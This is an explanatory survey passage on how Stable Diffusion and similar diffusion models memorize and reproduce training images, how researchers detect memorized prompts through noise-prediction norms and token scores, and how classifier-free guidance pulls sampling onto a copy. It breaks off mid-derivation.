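# How memorized training images show up inside diffusion models, and where they are stored

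## How diffusion models generate images, and what counts as copying one

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images by removing noise. During training, the network receives real images with random noise added and learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, a sampling program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise until a picture remains. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, released openly in 2022, also take a written prompt that guides the process.

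Most generated images match no training image. For certain prompts, however, Stable Diffusion turns almost any starting noise into a near-exact copy of one particular training image. Researchers call this memorization, and call a prompt that triggers it a memorized prompt. Most evidence on what happens inside the model during copying comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

### Adding noise and removing it

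Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the formulation that the memorization literature builds on. Write an image as a long list of numbers, $x_0$. A fixed noising process runs for $T$ steps (1,000 in their experiments), and each step shrinks the image slightly and adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

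These small steps collapse into a single jump. With $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product $(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_t)$ and $\epsilon$ for standard Gaussian noise,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ starts close to 1 and falls nearly to 0, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise.

The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, takes $x_t$ and $t$ and returns a *noise prediction*, its estimate of $\epsilon$. Each training iteration picks a training image and a random step $t$, adds the noise, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, an objective with no term that penalizes copying.

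Any noise prediction implies a guess at the finished image. Solving the jump formula for $x_0$ gives this *clean prediction*:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Early in generation it is usually a blur, since many different images could lie beneath the same noise.

The noise prediction also has a reading in terms of probability. Let $p_t$ be the density of noisy images at step $t$. The *score* is the gradient of its logarithm, an arrow at each point toward more probable noisy images, and a well-trained network supplies it up to a negative scale factor:

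$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Moving against the predicted noise therefore means moving uphill on the log density.

A sampler applies these quantities over and over. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use a deterministic version with 50 steps per image, in which one step reads

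$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

where $t-1$ stands for the next stop on the shortened schedule. The sampler computes the clean prediction and then mixes the same predicted noise back in at a slightly lower level. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds some fresh noise at each step. Without that addition, the random seed enters only through the starting noise $x_T$, and a memorized prompt is one for which many different starting points lead to the same picture.

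### What a perfectly trained model would produce

Suppose the network had unlimited capacity and training drove its error to the minimum. The function it would then compute has a closed formula. To state it, drop the shrinking factor and write a noisy image as $x = x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\sigma$ for the noise level. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average over all the images that could have produced $x$, each weighted by its probability. When the training set is finite, those candidates are the training images $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and nothing else. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, give the ideal denoiser as

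$$m_\sigma(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x,\sigma)\,y_i, \qquad w_i(x,\sigma) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\|x-y_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

The noise level $\sigma$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. If two training images have squared distances of 100 and 104 from $x$, the nearer one gets about 2% more weight than the other at $\sigma = 10$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it gets about 3,000 times as much, so the weighted average is effectively that one image.

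Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, computed the ideal denoiser's output for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs, and found that it approaches the mean of the whole dataset as the noise grows. They used the same sum to derive the score, $(m_\sigma(x) - x)/\sigma^2$, which points from the noisy image $x$ toward the weighted average $m_\sigma(x)$. A sampler that follows the score down to zero noise can end only at a training image. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states, as a consequence of its theorem on sampling, that the ideal denoiser always reproduces a training sample as the number of steps goes to infinity on a suitable schedule.

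A diffusion model that reached the exact optimum of its training objective would only copy its training images, so researchers have tried to explain why trained models produce anything new. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, attribute the novelty to the network's error. In a two-dimensional toy model where they controlled the size of the error, the ideal denoiser pulled sharply toward individual training points, while error made the pull less sharp and left a smoother field that generalized. Other researchers have credited the randomness of training or the network's extrapolation into regions that training never covered, and the question is still open.

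The number of training images strongly affects how often a model copies them. Dodson and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, one trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the other on 50,000. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By that rule, 92.2% of the first network's samples were copies, and none of the second's were. They then generated images with one network but switched to the other at certain noise levels. Using the 50,000-image network only at intermediate noise levels reduced the share of copies to zero, and the reverse swap raised it to 92.2%. Swaps at high or low noise levels barely changed the share of copies.

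Even the network that copied training images behaved very differently from the ideal denoiser. Dodson and colleagues gave it noisy versions of unseen test images and had it predict the clean image in a single step. The prediction collapsed onto one training image at most about 26% of the time, with the peak at intermediate noise levels. The ideal denoiser does this nearly always once $\sigma$ falls below 0.3. Its formula is best treated as a limiting case that shows which way the training objective pushes a network.

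### The parts of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise on latents, which are much smaller arrays than the pixel images they represent. A separate network called an autoencoder converts between the two. Its encoder compresses each image into a latent, and its decoder turns the last denoised latent back into a picture. For this model, $x_0$ in the formulas above is a latent.

The prompt goes through a text encoder taken from CLIP, a model trained to align images with their captions. The encoder works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns an embedding, a list of numbers, for each. It adds a beginning token before the prompt and an end token and padding tokens after it. Each embedding depends only on its own token and those before it. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross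 Attention* that the beginning token therefore carries no information about the prompt, while the end and padding tokens, which they call *summary tokens*, carry information about all of it. The autoencoder and the text encoder stay fixed while the rest of the model trains.

The rest is mainly a U-Net, the network that makes the noise prediction. It takes the latent down to lower resolutions, through a middle block, and back up again. Sixteen of its layers contain cross-attention, through which the image features take in the text. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, write the computation as follows, with $z_t$ for the image features at step $t$, $y$ for the prompt's embeddings, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for learned matrices:

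$$Q = z_t W_Q,\quad K = y W_K,\quad V = y W_V,\qquad \text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each row of $Q$, a query, belongs to one location in the image features. Its dot product with a token's key, a row of $K$, measures how well the two match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps these numbers in a moderate range, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The location then receives the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, the rows of $V$. Every layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices.

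Hintersdorf and colleagues note that in most text-to-image models, the noise predictor receives the prompt only through these layers. Any copying that depends on the prompt therefore also depends on these layers, wherever the model stores the image.

The last ingredient is *guidance* (in full, classifier-free guidance), which strengthens the prompt's effect. At each step the U-Net makes one noise prediction with the prompt's embedding $e_p$ and another with the embedding of an empty prompt, $e_\emptyset$. The sampler combines them:

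$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big]$$

The difference in brackets, called the *text-conditional noise prediction*, is what the prompt adds at this step. When $s = 1$, the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values of $s$ exaggerate the difference, so the image follows the prompt more closely.

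### How researchers established the copying

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, ran an early systematic search for copied training images. They generated images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 9,000 captions from LAION, the web-scraped collection of captioned images it was trained on, and looked for matches among 12 million training images. They mainly used SSCD, a copy-detection network trained to give a picture and a heavily altered version of it similar descriptors. The dot product of two images' descriptors measures their similarity. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, a level at which they saw a good deal of copying, though often only of an object or a background. That is probably an undercount, because the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced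 one particular sofa from LAION about 20% of the time.

A month later, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which most later work cites under Nicholas Carlini's name, applied a much stricter test that required near-identity in pixels. The team took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Ordinary prompts give different pictures for different seeds, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, the team flagged the result as a likely copy. Comparison with the training images confirmed 94 copies under their distance rule. The paper reports that inspection by eye found 13 more and gives a total of 109, although 94 and 13 add up to 107.

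Roughly a hundred images is very few for so large a search, even among the likeliest candidates. This count is also only a lower bound on how many images the model memorized. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that the early attacks relied on outside help such as known captions or access to the training set, and nobody has tried every caption.

These results put Stable Diffusion between the two CIFAR-10 networks. It has 890 million parameters and was first trained on more than two billion images, so it has less than half a parameter per image. It cannot come close to the ideal denoiser for the whole set, but it still reproduces a few of the images. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) formally defines a similar middle case, a "partially memorizing" denoiser that memorizes some of the training samples, and compares its training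 loss with that of a denoiser that generalizes.

Duplication in the training set is the most likely explanation for why models memorize these few images. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, though they had searched only among duplicated images. Somepalli and colleagues found that the training images behind their closest matches appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 for a random image. But a model can memorize an image without duplicates. Nasr and colleagues also extracted 3 of 500 unusual images that occurred only once in the training data of Imagen, a Google model. The same approach extracted none from Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 such images.

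Captions matter about as much. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) found that among clusters of heavily duplicated LAION images, Stable Diffusion v1.4 copied only those whose captions were also similar. The team then fine-tuned the later v2.1 on small datasets with different kinds of captions. Copying was lowest when every picture had the same caption and highest when each caption described its own picture. Giving each picture its own random six-token string produced less copying than describing it did. Copying rose with duplication when each image kept one fixed caption, but fell when the team spread 20 different captions over the duplicates. They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one item from the model's memory. The analogy fits the data, but these experiments do not look inside the network.

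### Webster's prompts and the kinds of copy

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) published a set of memorized prompts. Webster noticed that a memorized prompt yields a recognizable picture after a single denoising step, while an ordinary prompt yields a blur. He could therefore screen the 2 million most duplicated images with one network evaluation per caption, and he ran further computation only on the top candidates. Most studies of the model's internals draw on this set, typically on 500 of its prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.

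Webster distinguishes three relations between an output and the training data. In the plainest, which he calls a matching verbatim, the output is a near pixel-exact copy of the training image that the prompt captions. In the best-known case of *verbatim memorization*, reported by Nasr and colleagues, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" returns an almost identical copy of a portrait captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz".

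In *retrieval memorization*, the output matches a training image that has a different caption, so finding the source requires searching the dataset. Somepalli and colleagues give an example that counts as a match under their looser threshold. The picture generated from the caption "VAN GOGH CAFE TERASSE copy.jpg" most closely matched an image from the listing for a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle.

In *template memorization*, a model reproduces part of a training image, or its layout, but varies the content in fixed places. In Webster's example, from online carpet shops, the same photograph of a furnished room appears many times in LAION with the carpet in different colours, and the model generates the room with a carpet colour of its own. Many captions lead to many such variants, so no caption belongs to just one image. Wen and colleagues found that these partial copies produce a slightly weaker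 internal signal.

For Stable Diffusion v1, Webster counted 71 matching copies, 37 retrieved copies and 45 templates. For v2, whose developers removed duplicates before training, he counted 4 matching copies, no retrieved copies and 21 templates. Templates remained because they are rarely duplicates as whole images, and the repetition shows only after one masks out the part that varies. The matching copies tended to have duplicates in both image and caption, which is consistent with the fine-tuning results above. Webster's procedure misses some copies, such as those with a slightly different crop.

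### Scores for copies and for detectors

SSCD remains the usual measure of whether an output is a copy, though the threshold has risen. Wen and colleagues required a score above 0.7 between the generated and the memorized image, and later papers commonly use that threshold. Other groups have also reused their selection of 500 Webster prompts. The score has known weaknesses, such as the false matches that Somepalli and colleagues report between images with simple textures.

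A detector of memorized prompts gives each prompt a score and flags those with scores beyond a threshold. Researchers test it on a mix of memorized and ordinary prompts. Wen and colleagues used 2,000 ordinary prompts, drawn from LAION, the captioned-photo collection COCO, the prompt-sharing site Lexica.art and random strings, and assumed that the model had memorized none of them.

Two measures summarize the detector's performance. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen memorized prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The TPR at 1% FPR, or true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, is the share of memorized prompts the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of the ordinary ones, here 20 of the 2,000.

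The true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) is a stricter measure than AUC, and more relevant when memorization is rare. If one prompt in a thousand were memorized, a detector with a 1% FPR would raise about ten false alarms for every memorized prompt, even if it caught them all. The two measures can also differ widely. When Wen and colleagues tested the repeated-outputs method of Nasr and colleagues, with SSCD as the distance and 16 images per prompt, it reached an AUC of 0.934 but a TPR at 1% FPR of only 0.523, so at that threshold it missed nearly half of the memorized prompts.

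## Unusually large text-conditional noise predictions

For an ordinary prompt, the starting noise shapes much of the finished image. When Wen and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion different prompts but the same starting noise, the images often shared a layout and colour scheme. Wen's earlier work with other collaborators also suggested that one can trace a finished image back to its starting noise without knowing the prompt.

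A memorized prompt produces the same image from every seed, so the starting noise has almost no effect on the image. The deterministic sampler's only other input is the prompt, so the prompt must be changing the latent far more than usual. Wen and colleagues looked for that change in the model's noise predictions.

### The metric

Wen and colleagues take the norm of the text-conditional noise prediction (its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and average it over the sampling steps:

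$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big\|_2$$

Here $T$ is the number of sampling steps, 50 in their experiments. The guidance strength $s$ does not appear in the formula, but it affects $d$ indirectly by changing the latents $x_t$ after the first step. Guidance already requires both predictions, so the metric adds almost no computation.

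A high $d$ indicates memorization. At one point Wen and colleagues write that they identify memorization when the metric "falls beneath a tunable threshold", but this is almost certainly a slip, because it contradicts their plots, their results and their explanation of the method.

The average can also cover only the early steps, or even just the first one. At the first step the latent is pure noise, so there is no partly formed image to influence the predictions. Both predictions use the same noise, so a large gap between them has to come from what the trained network does with the prompt. This makes the first-step value particularly informative about memorization.

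Webster had used a similar number to find his memorized prompts in the first place. His "denoising confidence score" for a caption $c$ is

$$\text{DCS}(c) = \big\|\sigma_1\epsilon - D(\sigma_1\epsilon, c)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\sigma_1\epsilon$ is pure noise at the starting level and $D$ is the network's clean prediction from it. The score measures how much a single denoising step changes the noise. It involves no empty prompt, so it mixes the caption's effect with whatever the model would have done without a caption. Subtracting the second prediction, as Wen and colleagues do, isolates the caption's part.

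### How well it separates memorized from ordinary prompts

Wen and colleagues compared the metric with the repeated-outputs method ("agreement" in the table) on their 500 memorized and 2,000 ordinary prompts for Stable Diffusion v1. The table shows some of their results, with run times on one RTX A6000 graphics card.

| Method | Images per prompt | Steps | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
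| Metric $d$ | 1 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.760 | 0.199 |
| Metric $d$ | 1 | 10 | 0.989 | 0.944 | 1.866 |
| Metric $d$ | 1 | 50 | 0.989 | 0.934 | 9.584 |
| Metric $d$ | 4 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.912 | 0.794 |
| Metric $d$ | 32 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 14.96 |
| Agreement, pixel distance | 16 | 50 | 0.676 | 0.271 | 40.66 |
| Agreement, SSCD | 4 | 50 | 0.878 | 0.525 | 9.892 |
| Agreement, SSCD | 16 | 50 | 0.934 | 0.523 | 39.55 |
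| Agreement, SSCD | 32 | 50 | 0.940 | 0.530 | 79.47 |

With one image and one step, the metric detected 380 of the 500 memorized prompts at a 1% false positive rate. With ten steps, it detected 472. The agreement test with 16 images detected far fewer and took roughly 200 times as long as the one-step metric. Using 32 images hardly improved the test's results.

Using all 50 steps instead of ten did not improve the metric, and the true positive rate dropped slightly. The useful signal seems to lie in the early, noisy part of generation. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) may explain why, since it proves that metrics based on this norm work mainly where the log density curves about equally in all directions, as it generally does at high and medium noise.

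The agreement test has the opposite problem, since it needs nearly finished images. With SSCD and 16 images, its AUC was 0.515 after one step and 0.375 after ten, which is worse than guessing. Wen and colleagues do not explain the drop below chance. Perhaps ordinary images are still so blurred after ten steps that they resemble one another more than the memorized ones do.

Agreement between seeds can be detected earlier with a different measure. Webster had the model generate a picture from pure noise in one step, for four seeds per caption, and counted the edges that kept appearing in the same place. The blurs from ordinary captions mostly lack such edges. The method was less precise than his confidence score, with some false alarms from textures and plain backgrounds, but it did find copies. So the first step already contains both a large response to the prompt and, in many cases, the same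 rough outlines from every seed.

These detection results probably overstate how well the metric works. Webster selected candidates for Stable Diffusion v1 by their one-step confidence score, so a memorized prompt with a weak response at the first step was unlikely to enter his set. The experiment therefore can't show how many such prompts exist. It may also put the agreement test at a disadvantage, since the prompts were selected partly by a score closely related to the competing metric.

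Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) provide a different kind of evidence in *MemBench*, where they use the metric to search for memorized prompts without any training captions. The search starts from a sentence and repeatedly picks one word at random. BERT, a language model, proposes replacements, and the program computes the first-step metric $D(p)$ for each resulting prompt $p$. The program then picks one of these prompts at random, with probability proportional to $e^{D(p)/K}$, where the constant $K$ sets how strongly the search favours high values. Over many rounds, the search moves toward prompts to which the diffusion model responds strongly.

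The team then generated images from these prompts, used reverse image search to look for matches on the web, and checked the matches by eye. They report 3,000 memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 for Stable Diffusion 2. By their count, Webster's set has 345 for version 1 and 218 for version 2, although Wen and colleagues drew 500 from it for version 1.

This is good evidence that a high first-step value often leads to a real copy, even for prompts that nobody took from the training set. However, there were fewer independent discoveries than prompts, because a second stage of the search produced variations on memorized prompts found in the first. A search for high values also misses memorized prompts with low ones.

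The metric also needs a prompt. Jiang, Lin and colleagues point out that someone who owns an image may want to know whether a model has memorized it, without knowing any caption that would trigger it. Existing detectors mostly do not answer that question. Wen and colleagues also list as a limitation that $d$ does not give a probability of memorization.

### Which tokens produce the large response

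Somepalli and colleagues had noticed that some words in a memorized prompt matter far more than others, and that a prompt containing only these words can still produce the copy. Tokens that the copying depends on in this way are called *trigger tokens*. Trying combinations of words can reveal them, but this becomes slow for long prompts, so Wen and colleagues use the metric to score every token.

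Write $e$ for the prompt's embedding and $e^i$ for the part that belongs to the token at position $i$. The metric at one step is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_t,e)=\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big\|_2$$

and the token's significance score is the average length of its gradient:

$$SS_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla_{e^i}\mathcal{L}(x_t,e)\big\|_2$$

The gradient measures how fast $\mathcal{L}$ changes as each number in the token's embedding changes. A high score means that a small change to the embedding can raise or lower $\mathcal{L}$ a lot.

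To test whether the highest-scoring words trigger the copying, Wen and colleagues edited prompts and generated new images. For the memorized prompt "A painting of the Great Wave off Kanagawa by Katsushika Hokusai", changing the two highest-scoring words, "Wave" to "Swell" and "Kanagawa" to "Tokyo", largely stopped the copying, but removing "Great" and the artist's name did not. In a prompt about a pair of mountain goats in the Rocky Mountains, changing "goats" to "sheep" and deleting the final full stop had the same effect. The model still copied the image when the words "proudly, high" were removed and the Rocky Mountains were changed to the Blue Ridge Mountains.

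The full stop scored high, even though Hokusai's name would seem to identify the picture better. This suggests that the model responds partly to the exact string it saw in training, and not only to what the caption describes. The result is consistent with the idea that a specific caption acts as a key to one item in memory.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Wen and colleagues show a few examples and give no overall success rate for edits guided by the scores. The scores are also based on gradients, which describe very small changes to one embedding, whereas replacing a word makes a large change and also alters every later embedding, including those of the summary tokens. Deleting a full stop at the end of a prompt, for example, changes the summary tokens' embeddings but not those of the earlier words. So if an edit stops the copying, the token matters, but its effect may come through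 later embeddings rather than its own.

### Lowering the metric to see whether copying stops

High values of $d$ and copying could occur together without one depending on the other. Wen and colleagues tested a way to prevent copying that bears on this question. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the prompt's embedding by gradient descent until $\mathcal{L}$ fell to a target value between 1 and 5, in at most ten updates. They did this only at the first sampling step, but the values at later steps fell as well.

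For this test, they made Stable Diffusion memorize images by fine-tuning it on 200 LAION images, each repeated 200 times, together with 120,000 distinct images to preserve the model's general ability. They fine-tuned five models this way, each with a different set of memorized prompts. They measured copying with SSCD and how well the outputs matched the prompts with the CLIP score.

Copying fell as the metric fell. Lower targets generally reduced copying further, but the images then matched their prompts somewhat less well. This trade-off was still better than that of the best earlier method of this kind, which inserts one to eight random tokens into the prompt.

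This shows that copying in these models depends on something in the embedding that also produces the large response, but not that the size of the response causes the copying. Minimizing $\mathcal{L}$ pushes the embedding toward one that has the same effect as an empty prompt. If $\mathcal{L}$ reached zero, the first step would run as if the user had typed nothing, so it would be unsurprising if a prompt-dependent copy failed to appear. Almost any sufficiently strong weakening of the prompt would also prevent the copy.

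The comparison with random tokens helps a little, because the images still followed their prompts fairly well after copying dropped. But adjusting the embedding can change both the length and the direction of the text-conditional noise prediction. A cleaner test would shrink the prediction while keeping its direction fixed.

Hong and colleagues question whether results from deliberately overfitted models carry over to images that Stable Diffusion memorized in its original training. They tested methods for preventing copying on the pretrained models and found that all of them made images match their prompts less closely and could also lower image quality. The embedding adjustment would weaken the match to the prompt if a large text-conditional noise prediction contained some of the prompt's ordinary content along with whatever drives the copying, because minimizing the whole prediction would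 remove some of both.

Even a fully successful adjustment would reveal little about where the image is stored, since the weights that can produce it stay the same. Other inputs may also still produce the image. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, banned prompts containing "Afghan" because they led to close imitations of the well-known photograph of an Afghan girl. Wen and colleagues note that Midjourney could still generate the picture after the ban.

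A second experiment applied the metric during fine-tuning. The program skipped any training example in the current update if its text-conditional noise prediction was above a threshold. This also reduced copying, and lengthened a nine-hour run to about ten hours. The result indicates that the signal appears early enough in training to prevent some memorization. It is weaker evidence about cause, because skipping updates on heavily repeated images should reduce copying whatever the reason for skipping them.

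### De-identification marks in chest X-ray captions

In *The Devil is in the Prompts*, Dutt (2025) applied the metric and the token scores to MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with text from radiology reports. Before release, the curators had replaced personal details in the reports with a row of underscores. Dutt found that this marker was the highest-scoring token in the prompts with the highest values of $d$.

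Dutt computed $d$ for every unique prompt in MIMIC-CXR using RadEdit, an existing diffusion model whose training data included that dataset. A small group of prompts had much higher values than the rest. He labelled the top 1% as memorized and scored their individual tokens. He suggests that the marker stands out because it looks unlike any other token and occurs often, in 21,373 unique prompts. He thinks the model learned a spurious association between the marker and particular images.

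If the marker were a trigger token, removing it should make the outputs more varied. Dutt tried deleting it and replacing it with random words or random numbers. He generated 50 images from each version of the prompt and measured the average distance between them. The distance was 0.38 with the original prompt and between 0.42 and 0.45 after the changes. He concludes that these fixes are ineffective and that the problem has to be solved in training.

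Alternatively, the marker may not have been what made the outputs alike. Changing the highest-scoring tokens largely stopped the copying in the Great Wave example but made little difference here. The rest of the caption may be enough to produce the same image, or the token score may reflect something other than a trigger. The marker also appears in more than 21,000 prompts, so it could trigger a particular image only in combination with the words around it.

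A more basic problem is that the study does not show that these prompts produce copies. Some prompts will score in the top 1% whether or not the model has memorized anything. Dutt shows that images from one such prompt look alike across seeds, but he does not report comparing them with the training images. Chest X-rays resemble one another much more than web photographs do, and he gives no average distance for ordinary prompts to compare with the 0.38. The result is still a reason to suspect the marker.

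Later work partly supports the broader idea that captions matter for X-ray models. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) trained text-to-image models on MIMIC-CXR and compared the outputs with training images, using pixel distance, distance in the feature space of an X-ray model, and a network that estimates whether two X-rays come from the same patient. They found that rewritten captions improved image quality and lowered the risk of re-identifying patients. But rewriting a caption changes much more than one marker, and a generated X-ray can match a patient without being a copy of a training image.

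Captions cannot fully explain why models memorize medical images. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* reports memorization in models that take no text. These models make no text-conditional noise prediction, so $d$ is undefined for them. A large response to the prompt is therefore a sign only of copying that the prompt triggers.

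## How guidance pulls generation onto a memorized image

A large text-conditional noise prediction at the first step begins the copying, but a 50-step run has 49 more steps, each working on a latent that the earlier steps have changed. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) follows a memorized image through the whole run, with a derivation for an idealized model and measurements on Stable Diffusion. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) studies the same process experimentally, by changing when guidance acts and checking whether the copy still appears.

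### The first step

Write $\hat{x}_{t,p}$ for the clean prediction (the implied guess at the finished latent) with the prompt at step $t$ and $\hat{x}_{t,\emptyset}$ for the one with an empty prompt. Guidance combines these in the same way as the noise predictions, with the same strength $s$:

$$\hat{x}_{t,s} = \hat{x}_{t,\emptyset} + s\,\big(\hat{x}_{t,p} - \hat{x}_{t,\emptyset}\big)$$

Let $x^*$ be the latent of the memorized image and $m$ the average of all training latents. The first latent is pure noise, and an empty prompt gives no hint about which image to aim for, so the guess with the smallest expected error is close to $m$. A memorized prompt does give a hint. If the network has learned to pair this caption with $x^*$, it can guess $x^*$ immediately. The guided prediction is then

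$$\hat{x}_{T,s} \approx m + s\,(x^* - m)$$

At the common strength of 7.5, guidance pushes the prediction far past the memorized image. If one entry of the latent averages 0.1 over the training set and equals 0.5 in the memorized image, the guided prediction for that entry is 3.1.

Kim and colleagues justify the two halves of this formula separately. For the half with the prompt, take $x^*$, add noise $\epsilon$ as in training, and call the result $z$. The error of the clean prediction is then the training loss on this image and caption, multiplied by a constant:

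$$\big\|\hat{x}_{t,p}(z) - x^*\big\|^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z,e_p)\big\|^2$$

This is algebra and holds for any network, so a sufficiently low loss on the pair puts the clean prediction near $x^*$. However, the constant is large at the first step (199 if $\bar\alpha_T = 0.005$), so the formula guarantees little unless the loss is very small. Training also differs from sampling, because the training latent $z$ always keeps a faint trace of $x^*$, while the sampler starts from pure noise. The proof handles this by letting $\bar\alpha_T$ shrink toward zero, which makes the constant even larger.

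The argument about the prediction without the prompt needs stronger assumptions. Kim and colleagues assume that the network behaves like the ideal denoiser and that the latents have bounded size. Under those assumptions, the first prediction made without the prompt approaches $m$ as $\bar\alpha_T$ approaches zero.

A network that was ideal in every respect would copy far more than Stable Diffusion does, so the assumption can't explain why only some captions produce copies. In the derivation, that difference comes entirely from the loss on each pair, which Kim and colleagues take as given.

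### How the prompt reaches the promptless prediction

After the first step, the prompt can affect even the prediction that does not receive it. Rearranging the deterministic sampling step gives

$$x_{t-1} = \gamma_t\,x_t + \eta_t\,\hat{x}_{t,s}, \qquad \gamma_t = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad \eta_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - \gamma_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$$

The weight $\eta_t$ is small while the latent is still mostly noise, so the exaggerated first prediction moves the latent only a little. Let $\Delta_t = \hat{x}_{t,p} - \hat{x}_{t,\emptyset}$ be the difference between the two clean predictions, and let $x^\emptyset_{t-1}$ be the latent the same step would have produced without the prompt. The guided latent differs from $x^\emptyset_{t-1}$ by $s\,\eta_t\,\Delta_t$.

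At the next step, the network makes both predictions from this shifted latent. The text input to the promptless prediction is still empty, but the latent now leans toward $x^*$. Kim and colleagues compute the resulting change exactly:

$$\hat{x}_{t-1,\emptyset}(x_{t-1}) - \hat{x}_{t-1,\emptyset}(x^\emptyset_{t-1}) = s\,\eta_t \int_0^1 J\big(z_t(u)\big)\,\Delta_t\,du$$

Here $z_t(u)$ runs in a straight line from the promptless latent to the guided one, and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix describing how the promptless prediction responds to small changes in the latent. The change is large when guidance is strong, when the two predictions differ, and when the network is sensitive in the direction of that difference.

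As the promptless prediction moves toward $x^*$, the overshoot shrinks. When it has covered 90% of the distance from $m$ to $x^*$, and the prediction with the prompt is already at $x^*$, guidance at 7.5 overshoots by 65% of that distance. At 99%, the overshoot is 6.5%. The finished latent is simply the last guided clean prediction, so its error is

$$x_0 - x^* = \big(\hat{x}_{1,p} - x^*\big) + (s-1)\,\Delta_1$$

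Even a perfect prediction with the prompt would not guarantee a copy, because guidance multiplies any remaining difference between the predictions with and without the prompt by 6.5. The copy is complete when both predictions point to $x^*$.

The derivation gives the change at each step as an integral, but it does not prove that the changes add up to $x^*$. The final agreement is also weak evidence of what the network could do without the prompt. By then the latent contains very little noise and already shows the picture, so a good denoiser should return it whatever the text input.

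### Why a small difference can mean two opposite things

Kim and colleagues use a simple probability model to show that closer agreement between the two predictions does not mean the copying has progressed further.

Treat $x^*$ as one candidate among many for the image beneath the noise. Let $q_p$ be its prior probability given the prompt and $q_\emptyset$ its prior probability without one. The current latent then supplies evidence $\lambda$, the logarithm of a ratio: how likely this noisy latent would be if $x^*$ lay beneath it, divided by its average likelihood under the other candidates. At $\lambda = 0$, the latent favours neither $x^*$ nor the rest. The model assumes that $\lambda$ is the same with and without the prompt. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of $x^*$ in each case, and the gap $G$ between them:

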